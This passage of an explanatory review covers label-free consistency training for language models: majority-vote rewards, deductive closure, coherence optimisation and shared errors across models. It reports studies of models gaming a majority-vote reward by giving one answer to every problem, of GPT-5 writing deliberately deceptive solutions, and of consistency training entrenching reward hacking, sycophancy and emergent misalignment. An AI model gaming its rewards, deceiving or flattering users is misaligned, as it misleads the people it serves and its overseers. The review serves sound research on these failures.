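| WiC (whether a word has the same sense twice), Qwen2.5 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 11.5 | 10.0 |
| WiC, Llama 3.2 | 59.5 | 65.1 | 35.4 | 29.8 |
| Average of all 11, Qwen2.5 | 66.9 | 78.5 | 47.5 | 56.5 |

On most datasets, the majority answer was right often enough that agreement and accuracy rose together. Where the original model was weak, agreement still rose but accuracy stayed flat or fell. Training without the second part of the method raised F1 by 8.4 points, compared with 8.9 for the full method, so most of the average gain came from the majority vote. The training objective used no labels, but Hejabi and colleagues used labelled questions to choose which version of the trained model to keep.

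### Does consistency alone make retrieval more accurate?

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes a method for retrieval systems, where rewording a question can change the documents found. The method trains only the language model, not the search engine. The model writes four answers to each of six wordings of a question. Each answer's reward is its average similarity to the answers to the other wordings, measured mainly by shared words.

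The best-known results come from training that also rewarded answers for matching a reference. With both rewards, Llama-3.1-8B's exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 56% to 77%. The paper also reports that consistency alone raised accuracy, based on a smaller test with Qwen-2.5-3B:

| Reward | Exact match | Contains the reference answer | Consistent pairs of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0 | 58.0 | 73.0 |
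| Consistency only | 51.5 | 59.0 | 79.0 |
| Accuracy only | 54.0 | 60.4 | 75.0 |
| Both | 60.0 | 68.0 | 81.8 |

Exact match rose by 9.5 points, but the share of answers that contain the reference answer rose by only 1 point. For example, "The capital is Paris" contains the reference answer "Paris" but doesn't match it exactly. Most of the exact-match gain therefore seems to come from changes in wording. A reward for shared words probably favours short, standard answers, which are more likely to match the reference exactly.

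Even this test used some outside information. The model that reworded the questions was given the reference answer, because without it the meaning tended to change. For example, a question about a person's nationality became one about their ethnic background. Training a model to give the same answer to two different questions would teach it an error. On HotpotQA, exact-match accuracy was 37.0% on the original questions, 36.4% on rewordings written with the answer, and 27.4% on rewordings written without it.

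The experiments on long answers used no reference answers. Llama's consistency rose by 10 points on ELI5, a set of open-ended questions, and by 6 points on Natural Questions. Its accuracy, as rated by another model, rose from 74% to 78% on ELI5 but fell from 61% to 59% on Natural Questions. Qwen's accuracy on ELI5 rose much more, from 38% to 58%. Without this training, however, Qwen reached 52% when the researchers made its choice of tokens somewhat more random. Much of its gain may therefore have little to do with consistency.

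### Training on a statement's consequences

Rewording leaves a question's meaning unchanged. An earlier method, from Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, uses logical consequences instead:

1. The model writes a set of statements, called seeds.
2. For each seed, it writes other statements that follow from it or contradict it.
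3. It estimates the probability that each statement is true, and software picks the most probable set of labels that breaks none of the logical links.
4. Training makes the statements labelled true more likely. For fact-checking, the model also learns to label the others false.

Suppose the seed is "Venus is larger than Earth" and the model gives it a probability of 55%. The model gives "Earth is smaller than Venus" 30% and "Earth is larger than Venus" 80%. If the seed is true, the second statement must be true and the third false, which has a probability of 0.55 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03. Labelling the first two false and the third true has a probability of 0.45 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.25. This is higher, so the method correctly rejects the seed, even though the model rated it more likely true than false.

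Akyürek and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (four labelled examples in the prompt) | 71.7% |
| Seeds only | 80.0% |
| Seeds and related statements, without the consistency step | 77.5% |
| Seeds and related statements, with the consistency step | 83.5% |
| 20 claims with correct labels | 77.2% |

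Training on the seeds alone added 8 points, and the consistency step added another 6. Some of the 8-point gain may come from practice with the task, since Shrivastava and colleagues found that even randomly labelled examples can help. Each trained result is an average of three runs that varied by roughly 3 to 5 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The method used no outside information apart from a few worked examples in the prompts.

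Akyürek and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of this training must help under certain conditions. If a seed is at least 80% likely to be correct, the training is guaranteed to help when seeing a correct seed raises the model's chance of answering a related question correctly by a factor of at least 1/0.8, for example from 60% to at least 75%. The method therefore works best when the model usually gets the seeds right but often fails to use them.

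### Majority votes as a reward

Reinforcement learning can repeat this kind of self-training thousands of times. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each maths problem. They treated the most common final answer as correct and gave each solution 1 point if it reached that answer and 0 if it didn't.

If a model solves a problem correctly 45% of the time and splits its errors evenly between two other answers, the majority vote will usually be right, but if the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, the vote will usually be wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that this reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct. If training affected each problem separately, it could therefore make a single attempt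 only as accurate as the original model's majority vote. In practice, the model uses the same weights for all problems, so training on one problem can improve or worsen its reasoning on others.

At first, training on any of three problem sets roughly doubled the model's accuracy on competition problems outside the training data. With two of the sets, the model did about as well as one trained on correct answers. With the third, DAPO, a set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy rose just as fast at the start. It peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about 75% of what training on correct answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. The model began writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. Its reward jumped at the same time because all its attempts agreed.

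*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a similar collapse in Qwen2.5-3B. After 846 steps of training on science problems, the model answered 0 to both a question about dissolving sugar and one about a spinning wheel. Its written reasoning contained the right answers, but it replaced them at the last step. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models which collapsed in this way kept most of their reasoning in order and did about as well on other tasks as before. A collapsed model may therefore still have the knowledge to answer correctly.

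### Why one answer takes over

Because the model uses the same weights for every problem, training that makes the answer 0 slightly more likely on one problem also makes it slightly more likely on others, where it can start to win votes and be rewarded too. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that this feedback ends with the model giving the same answer to every problem.

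More training data makes the problem worse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites a finding that training on 128 or fewer problems was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently led models to game the reward. In its own experiments, collapse also increased with the number of problems and with the original model's uncertainty. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) suggests that the outcome depends on whether the errors in the votes have something in common. Unrelated errors largely cancel out when training averages over many problems, but shared ones add up.

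Researchers have tried several remedies. Shafayat and colleagues stopped training when performance peaked, which they could detect only by using a small set of problems with known answers. *Don't Peek at the Answer* proposes leaving the final answer out of each update, so the reward changes only the reasoning before it. This may not be enough, because in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* removing the imbalance between answers led to a different kind of collapse, and accuracy still fell. *Co-rewarding* adds rephrased questions to training.

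A model can also combine its current votes with earlier ones. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, trained models to judge which of two answers is better. If the current votes slightly favour the first answer but past labels strongly favour the second, the method chooses the second. Qwen3-8B's average score on five tests rose from 70.9 before training to 73.5 with the full method, compared with 71.7 after training on plain majority votes and 72.5 after training on human labels. Removing the past labels from the method lowered the score to 70.4. The researchers still used human labels to remove examples that the model already judged correctly every time.

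### What a tie to the original model can prevent

Most of these methods include the KL penalty described earlier, which grows as the model moves away from its original probabilities. To estimate the penalty's effect in a simplified case, suppose a model's most common answer to a typical problem has a probability of 60%, so attempts score 0.6 points on average. If all attempts agreed, each would score 1 point, a gain of 0.4. When an answer with an original probability of p becomes certain, the penalty is β · ln(1/p), where β is the penalty's strength.

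| Change | Gain in reward | Penalty at β = 0.001 | Penalty at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer of 0 goes from one in a million to 100% | 0.4 | 0.014 | 0.69 |
| The most common answer goes from 60% to 100% | 0.4 | 0.0005 | 0.026 |

At 0.001, the value Shafayat and colleagues used, the penalty is far too small to outweigh the reward gained by collapse. At 0.05, the value in the retrieval experiments with long answers, it outweighs the reward for answering 0 to everything. But neither value discourages the model from becoming certain of an answer it already prefers, so the penalty offers almost no protection against misconceptions.

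### Avoiding vague answers

The easiest way for a model to avoid contradictions in a long answer is to write less. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, try to prevent this by rewarding a model for including facts it knows as well as for avoiding errors. They ask the original model each question eight times, split its answers into claims and check every claim against Wikipedia. They use the supported claims as a checklist for that question, and train a small model on both the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a new claim is true.

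The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B on LongWiki, a test of long answers. Precision is the percentage of claims that documents support, and coverage measures how many supported facts an answer includes.

| Reward | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.5 | 66.1 |
| The model's own estimate of what is true | 56.7 | 49.8 |
| Checklist only | 42.4 | 67.8 |
| Truth estimates only | 72.4 | 36.9 |
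| Full method | 55.2 | 68.1 |

Only the full method clearly improved precision without reducing coverage. Using the model's own judgement, which needs no outside information, made answers more precise but greatly reduced coverage. On another test, LongFact, relying on self-judgement cut coverage from 61 to 23.

The method uses Wikipedia to determine which claims count as correct before reinforcement learning begins. The paper's description of its training as free of external retrieval is therefore true only of the reinforcement learning stage. The method also uses a separate reward model for general quality. Its results are evidence for training with documents, and they don't show that a model can become more truthful just by agreeing with itself.

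### What consistency training assumes, costs and achieves

These methods assume that the questions are related in the way the rule requires, and that the model's most common or most probable answers are usually right. They also need something to prevent trivial solutions, which in practice was often a small amount of outside information, such as labelled questions for choosing when to stop training.

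Most of the extra computation happens during training, and the trained model takes no more computation to answer a question than before. Majority votes add no computation to reinforcement learning that already samples many answers to each question. Group similarity rewards require comparing answers with each other, but comparing each answer with three others worked well enough. That training ran on eight A100 processors. Li, Wang and colleagues spent 20 hours preparing their checklists and reward models. After that, computing the rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for a reward that searched for evidence each time. A hard constraint requires no training, but the model may have to attempt each answer several times.

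Flip-Flop Consistency raised agreement by 12 points and F1 by 9 points on average. In the retrieval test on TriviaQA, rewarding consistency alone raised consistency by 6 points and the share of responses containing the correct answer by 1 point. Deductive closure training raised fact-checking accuracy by 12 points. Majority-vote training roughly doubled accuracy on competition maths before the collapse on DAPO. The method that used Wikipedia cut the share of unsupported claims on LongWiki from 56.5% to 44.8%, which is the clearest measurement of hallucination in free text.

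## When agreement leads to truth and when it does not

Several methods in the last two sections, such as ICM and training on majority votes, made models more accurate without showing them any correct answers. Rearranging a model's own answers can't add information about the world, so the information behind these gains must have been in the model already.

### Where the information comes from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that it comes from pretraining. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability, which is the probability the model gives to all the answers together. To compute it, software puts the questions in any order and looks up how probable each answer is, given the ones before it:

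coherence = Σ log₂ p(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1)

Suppose we ask a model for Marie Curie's birth year and her age at the end of 1903, and it gives the possible pairs of answers these probabilities:

| Birth year | Age | Joint probability | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1867 | 36 | 0.4 | 1.3 bits |
| 1863 | 40 | 0.3 | 1.7 bits |
| 1863 | 39 | 0.3 | 1.7 bits |
| 1863 | 36 | 0 | – |

Taken separately, the most likely year is "1863" (60%) and the most likely age is "36" (40%). A model that gives its most likely answer to each question in separate conversations therefore contradicts itself, even though the most likely pair of answers is the true one.

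The last column shows how coherence relates to compression. An efficient code needs about −log₂ p bits to describe a set of answers with probability p, so the most coherent set also has the shortest description. When there are many questions, a rule that all the answers follow makes the description much shorter. If a model assigns 95% probability to each of 1,000 true-or-false labels given the earlier ones, the whole set takes 74 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for random labels.

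The model's knowledge affects the result through the probabilities. If the training text had often repeated the wrong year, and the model gave "1863" and "40" a joint probability of 0.5, the same search would return that pair.

This account covers several existing methods. Debate, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides and revise their arguments in response to each other, fits it exactly. ICM is closely related, but it predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

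### What the theory proves

The theory is on its firmest ground when some correct answers are available. Suppose we know the answers to N randomly chosen questions. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of any set of answers on all the questions differs from its accuracy on those N by at most

√((2b + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

where b is the description length of the set in bits. With 500 known answers and δ at 1%, this comes to 40 percentage points for a set that takes 74 bits. For a set that takes 1,000 bits it comes to 142 points, which rules out nothing. The guarantee is loose, but it does favour short descriptions.

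The main theorem is about which model should supply the probabilities. Qiu and colleagues consider the set of answers with the highest accuracy on the known questions after subtracting a penalty of the size above, and they prove a lower bound on its overall accuracy in very unlucky cases (when δ is tiny). The bound is highest when the probabilities come from the model closest to the process that generated the true answers, and the best available candidate is a pretrained model. They point out that having the highest lower bound doesn't make a method the best in practice, and they haven't compared theirs with alternatives.

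With no known answers, N is zero and the bound is infinite. For this case they only conjecture that the pretraining text can stand in for the known answers. Maximising coherence alone would then give about the same result, as long as the number of new questions is in proportion to the amount of relevant text. Their argument is heuristic and relies on two approximations they haven't proved. They also warn that the loss of accuracy can be arbitrarily large when the questions come from a niche that the text hardly covers. This exception matters because people most want label-free methods for questions that nobody has answered yet.

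The search could also find a conspiracy theory, since these are often coherent too. According to the paper, a pretrained model's training data includes plenty of text that contradicts such theories, which lowers their joint probability. The paper also gives a condition: the true set of answers must have a shorter description than the average set drawn from the model. Without labels, however, meeting this condition isn't enough. Suppose a model assigns a misconception 40% probability, the truth 30% and three other answers 10% each. The truth takes 1.7 bits to describe and the average answer takes 2.0, so the condition holds, but the search returns the misconception because it takes only 1.3.

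The experiments are small. In one, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters repeatedly resampled its answers to 100 school maths problems, using some of its other answers as examples. Over 40 rounds, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires the correct answers. Meta reports 44.4% for this model on the same test with a different prompt, so the resampling may mostly have recovered an ability that the model already had but did not show with the starting prompt.

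In the other experiment, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, scored GPT-5's solutions to groups of about five related problems in advanced mathematics. GPT-5 had written some solutions honestly and others under instructions to be wrong but convincing. The small model assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored them one at a time, but the honest solutions raised each other's probability more. A possible reason is that a false argument has to avoid true statements that would expose it, so it fits less well with solutions to related problems. The experiment covers only deception on request, which may be easier to detect than deception a model learns in training.

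### Errors must not be shared

Philosophers have long had a version of this debate. Coherentists hold that our beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. In 1946 C. I. Lewis compared coherent beliefs to witnesses who agree in court when none of them is reliable enough to settle the case alone. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* explains that if the witnesses were lying, it would be surprising for them all to name the same person.

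Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and each witness names the culprit 30% of the time and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. The table gives the probability that Smith is guilty when every witness names him.

| Witnesses | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 30% of the time, independent | 30% | 62% | 86% |
| Right 10% of the time (pure chance), independent | 10% | 10% | 10% |
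| Right 30% of the time, but the others repeat the first | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Agreement is evidence only if each witness does better than chance and they don't all make the same mistakes. In *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, Roche accepts that witnesses need some credibility of their own. He argues that this is compatible with coherentism, because coherentists can allow beliefs some credibility too.

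When a model guesses a birthday, its wrong answers vary from sample to sample, so the samples are unlikely to agree on a wrong date. But if the model learned a misconception from its training text, ten samples can all repeat the same error, so their agreement does not show that the answer is true.

Asking several models helps most when they make different errors. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, explains that crowds of human forecasters do well because their errors are partly independent and cancel out in the average. Language models share much of their training text, so their errors are less likely to be independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%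 of the questions. Shared errors may not explain the whole gap, because weak models also lower the majority's score.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the shared error is

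p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, they would wrongly agree on 4% of false claims. That share rises to 8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average for the yes-or-no answers of 15 open models.

Pairing models from different developers helped only a little. When classifiers read the models' activations, the correlation fell from 0.36 within a model family to 0.26 across families, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type of classifier, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The first term of the formula doesn't depend on correlation, so a more accurate second model can be a better check than one that differs more from the first.

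### Truth must be the most salient pattern

Even when errors are independent, agreement may not lead to truth if the strongest pattern in the answers is something else, such as style. Qiu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 12 science questions and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job. The model then resampled each answer in light of the others for 2,048 rounds. The science answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers chose this example because the effect was strong, and two other set-ups gave less consistent results.

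Canavan and colleagues tested such failures systematically. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to maths problems, one correct and one incorrect, and used label-free methods to pick out the correct one. Then they added a distraction to one solution in each pair, chosen at random:

- A remark that a professor had given the same answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points.
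- Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops changed it by less than 5 points for most methods.
- Rewriting the solution in the past or future tense changed it by less than 2 points for most methods.

A professor's opinion is usually evidence, though, and the model had no way to detect that this professor was right only half the time.

The next test, where the failures are harder to excuse, used public statements checked by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. Each statement had a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. Every method sorted the statements mainly by leaning when the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, as it should, but nearly all still did so when the question was whether the statement was factually correct. Similarly, when the question was which online comments were sexually explicit, most methods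 matched the labels for toxicity about as well as the labels for sexual explicitness, or better.

The methods also had trouble recognising questions without a true answer. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and ran the test on Llama 3.1 70B. A good method would score the opinions in the middle, between true and false. Every label-free method stayed below 60% on a measure where 50% means that the two kinds of item have the same score distribution and nearly 100% is ideal.

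Failures like these are easy to miss. A developer who ran one of the methods on political statements would get confident labels that follow a clear rule, but would have no accuracy figure to check. A coherence score wouldn't help, because labels that sort statements by political leaning are coherent too. A trial on maths problems with known answers would be falsely reassuring. The researchers are particularly concerned about uses such as detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice, where a bad method could go undetected until it failed badly.

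They tried two remedies. The first combined up to 256 simple classifiers, in the hope that at least some would track truth. The second added labels from a much easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger. On the PolitiFact statements, ensembles built from principal components were the only methods that matched factual correctness better than they matched political leaning. Easy labels helped in a test with malicious computer commands, where 99% or 100% of the training examples were harmless. A classifier trained only on the number comparisons reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, where no other method got above 0.75, but only 0.67 with the smaller model. No method was reliable across all the tests, though none involved fine-tuning the model.

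### Training can entrench a bad habit

Training a model to be consistent can strengthen whatever it already does consistently, including agreeing with users who are wrong. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained 108 versions of seven openly available models, each to misbehave in one of four ways, and then applied seven consistency methods.

Some versions exploited loopholes in how a task was scored (reward hacking). Others became broadly harmful after training on bad advice in one narrow area, such as risky financial tips (emergent misalignment). Still others rated restaurants by an irrelevant word in the review (spurious correlations). The sycophantic versions confirmed users' wrong answers, for example that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 rather than 6.

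The last two columns of the table show the average change, in percentage points, for two methods that train a model to ignore a misleading cue in the prompt. One matches the model's activations with and without the cue, and the other matches its answers.

| Behaviour | Runs in which it became rarer | Matching activations | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
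| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Consistency training usually reduced two of the bad behaviours but usually made sycophancy worse. This complicates the argument of Pres and colleagues, who use sycophancy as a leading example of what consistency training should fix. They acknowledge the new result.

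Many consistency methods generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that this makes misbehaviour more common if higher-scoring answers are more often bad, and less common if they are more often good. Suppose 40% of a model's answers flatter the user and the method keeps the highest-scoring of three. It will keep a flattering answer 78% of the time if flattering answers always score higher than the others, and 6% of the time if they always score lower. The same reasoning applies to false answers.

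In the experiments, scores mostly had little to do with misbehaviour, so this explains only part of the results. The researchers therefore trained models on a single ordinary answer to each prompt, without selection. Reward hacking fell by 7 points and sycophancy barely changed. Selecting the answer the model was most confident in raised sycophancy by 4 points, and having the model improve its own draft raised it by 8. Much of the fall in reward hacking may therefore come simply from training on the model's own output, while the rise in sycophancy seems to come from selecting or refining answers.

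Their explanation is that the sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely. Misconceptions similarly tend to be consistent, while guesses vary.

The effect of consistency training also depends on how the model behaves beforehand. Earlier studies used the two cue-based methods to reduce sycophancy, but their models usually answered honestly without the cue, so they had honest answers to copy. The models in the new study were already sycophantic. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 20 points in Llama base models and hardly changed it in versions already trained on human feedback. These cases are artificial, and the direction of the effect may also depend on model size. Reward hacking increased in a few exploratory runs with 70-billion-parameter models.

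### An anchor outside the model

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two classic objections to coherentism. The isolation objection is that a system of beliefs can fit together perfectly without any contact with reality. The alternative systems objection is that for any coherent system, we can conceive of others that are just as coherent but contradict it.

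Gorbett and colleagues prove a similar result about pairs of models. Suppose two models judge two claims, that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, we know without labels that they share an error. But if both accept only the second claim, they look like two models that agree on the truth. No number of unlabelled answers can distinguish this kind of shared error from correct agreement unless we assume something about which claims are true.

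Greater consistency can make shared errors harder to find. When the models answered directly, 71% to 98% of their shared errors showed up as contradictions of this kind, partly because the models tended to say yes. Correcting for that tendency lowered the range to 30% to 78% on three of the four datasets. On the same three datasets, classifiers trained on both claims in each pair rarely contradicted themselves, and only 5% to 39% of their shared errors showed up this way.

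A coherent explanation can also be wrong. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had language models tune software compilers and the settings of machine-learning programs. The models' changes to compilers often worked even though their explanations of why were often wrong, while their explanations for machine-learning settings were often right but the changes often failed. The explanations were equally coherent in both cases, so a reader couldn't have told from the text which were right. The study covers only these two tasks.

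Most coherentists answer the classic objections by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. On this view, coherence can strengthen beliefs that already have a little support, but it can't justify beliefs from scratch. Qiu and colleagues cite special relativity as an example of progress through coherence, since it resolved a conflict between the fixed speed of light and the behaviour of fast-moving objects. Both sides of that conflict rested on measurements.

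How much outside information a model needs depends on which alternatives to the truth it has to rule out. Among the PolitiFact statements, factual correctness and political leaning are unrelated, so labels based on one should match labels based on the other about half the time. Ten correct labels would almost always be enough to tell which of the two a method had found, because the chance that labels based on political leaning would match all ten is about one in a thousand.

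Truth and popular belief are much harder to tell apart because they agree on most questions. If they differ on 2% of questions, a random sample of ten labelled questions has an 82% chance of including none where they differ, and it takes about 150 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. The labels also have to be right on the questions that most people get wrong. Someone who shares a misconception will label it true, so correcting it takes a document, a measurement or an expert who knows better.
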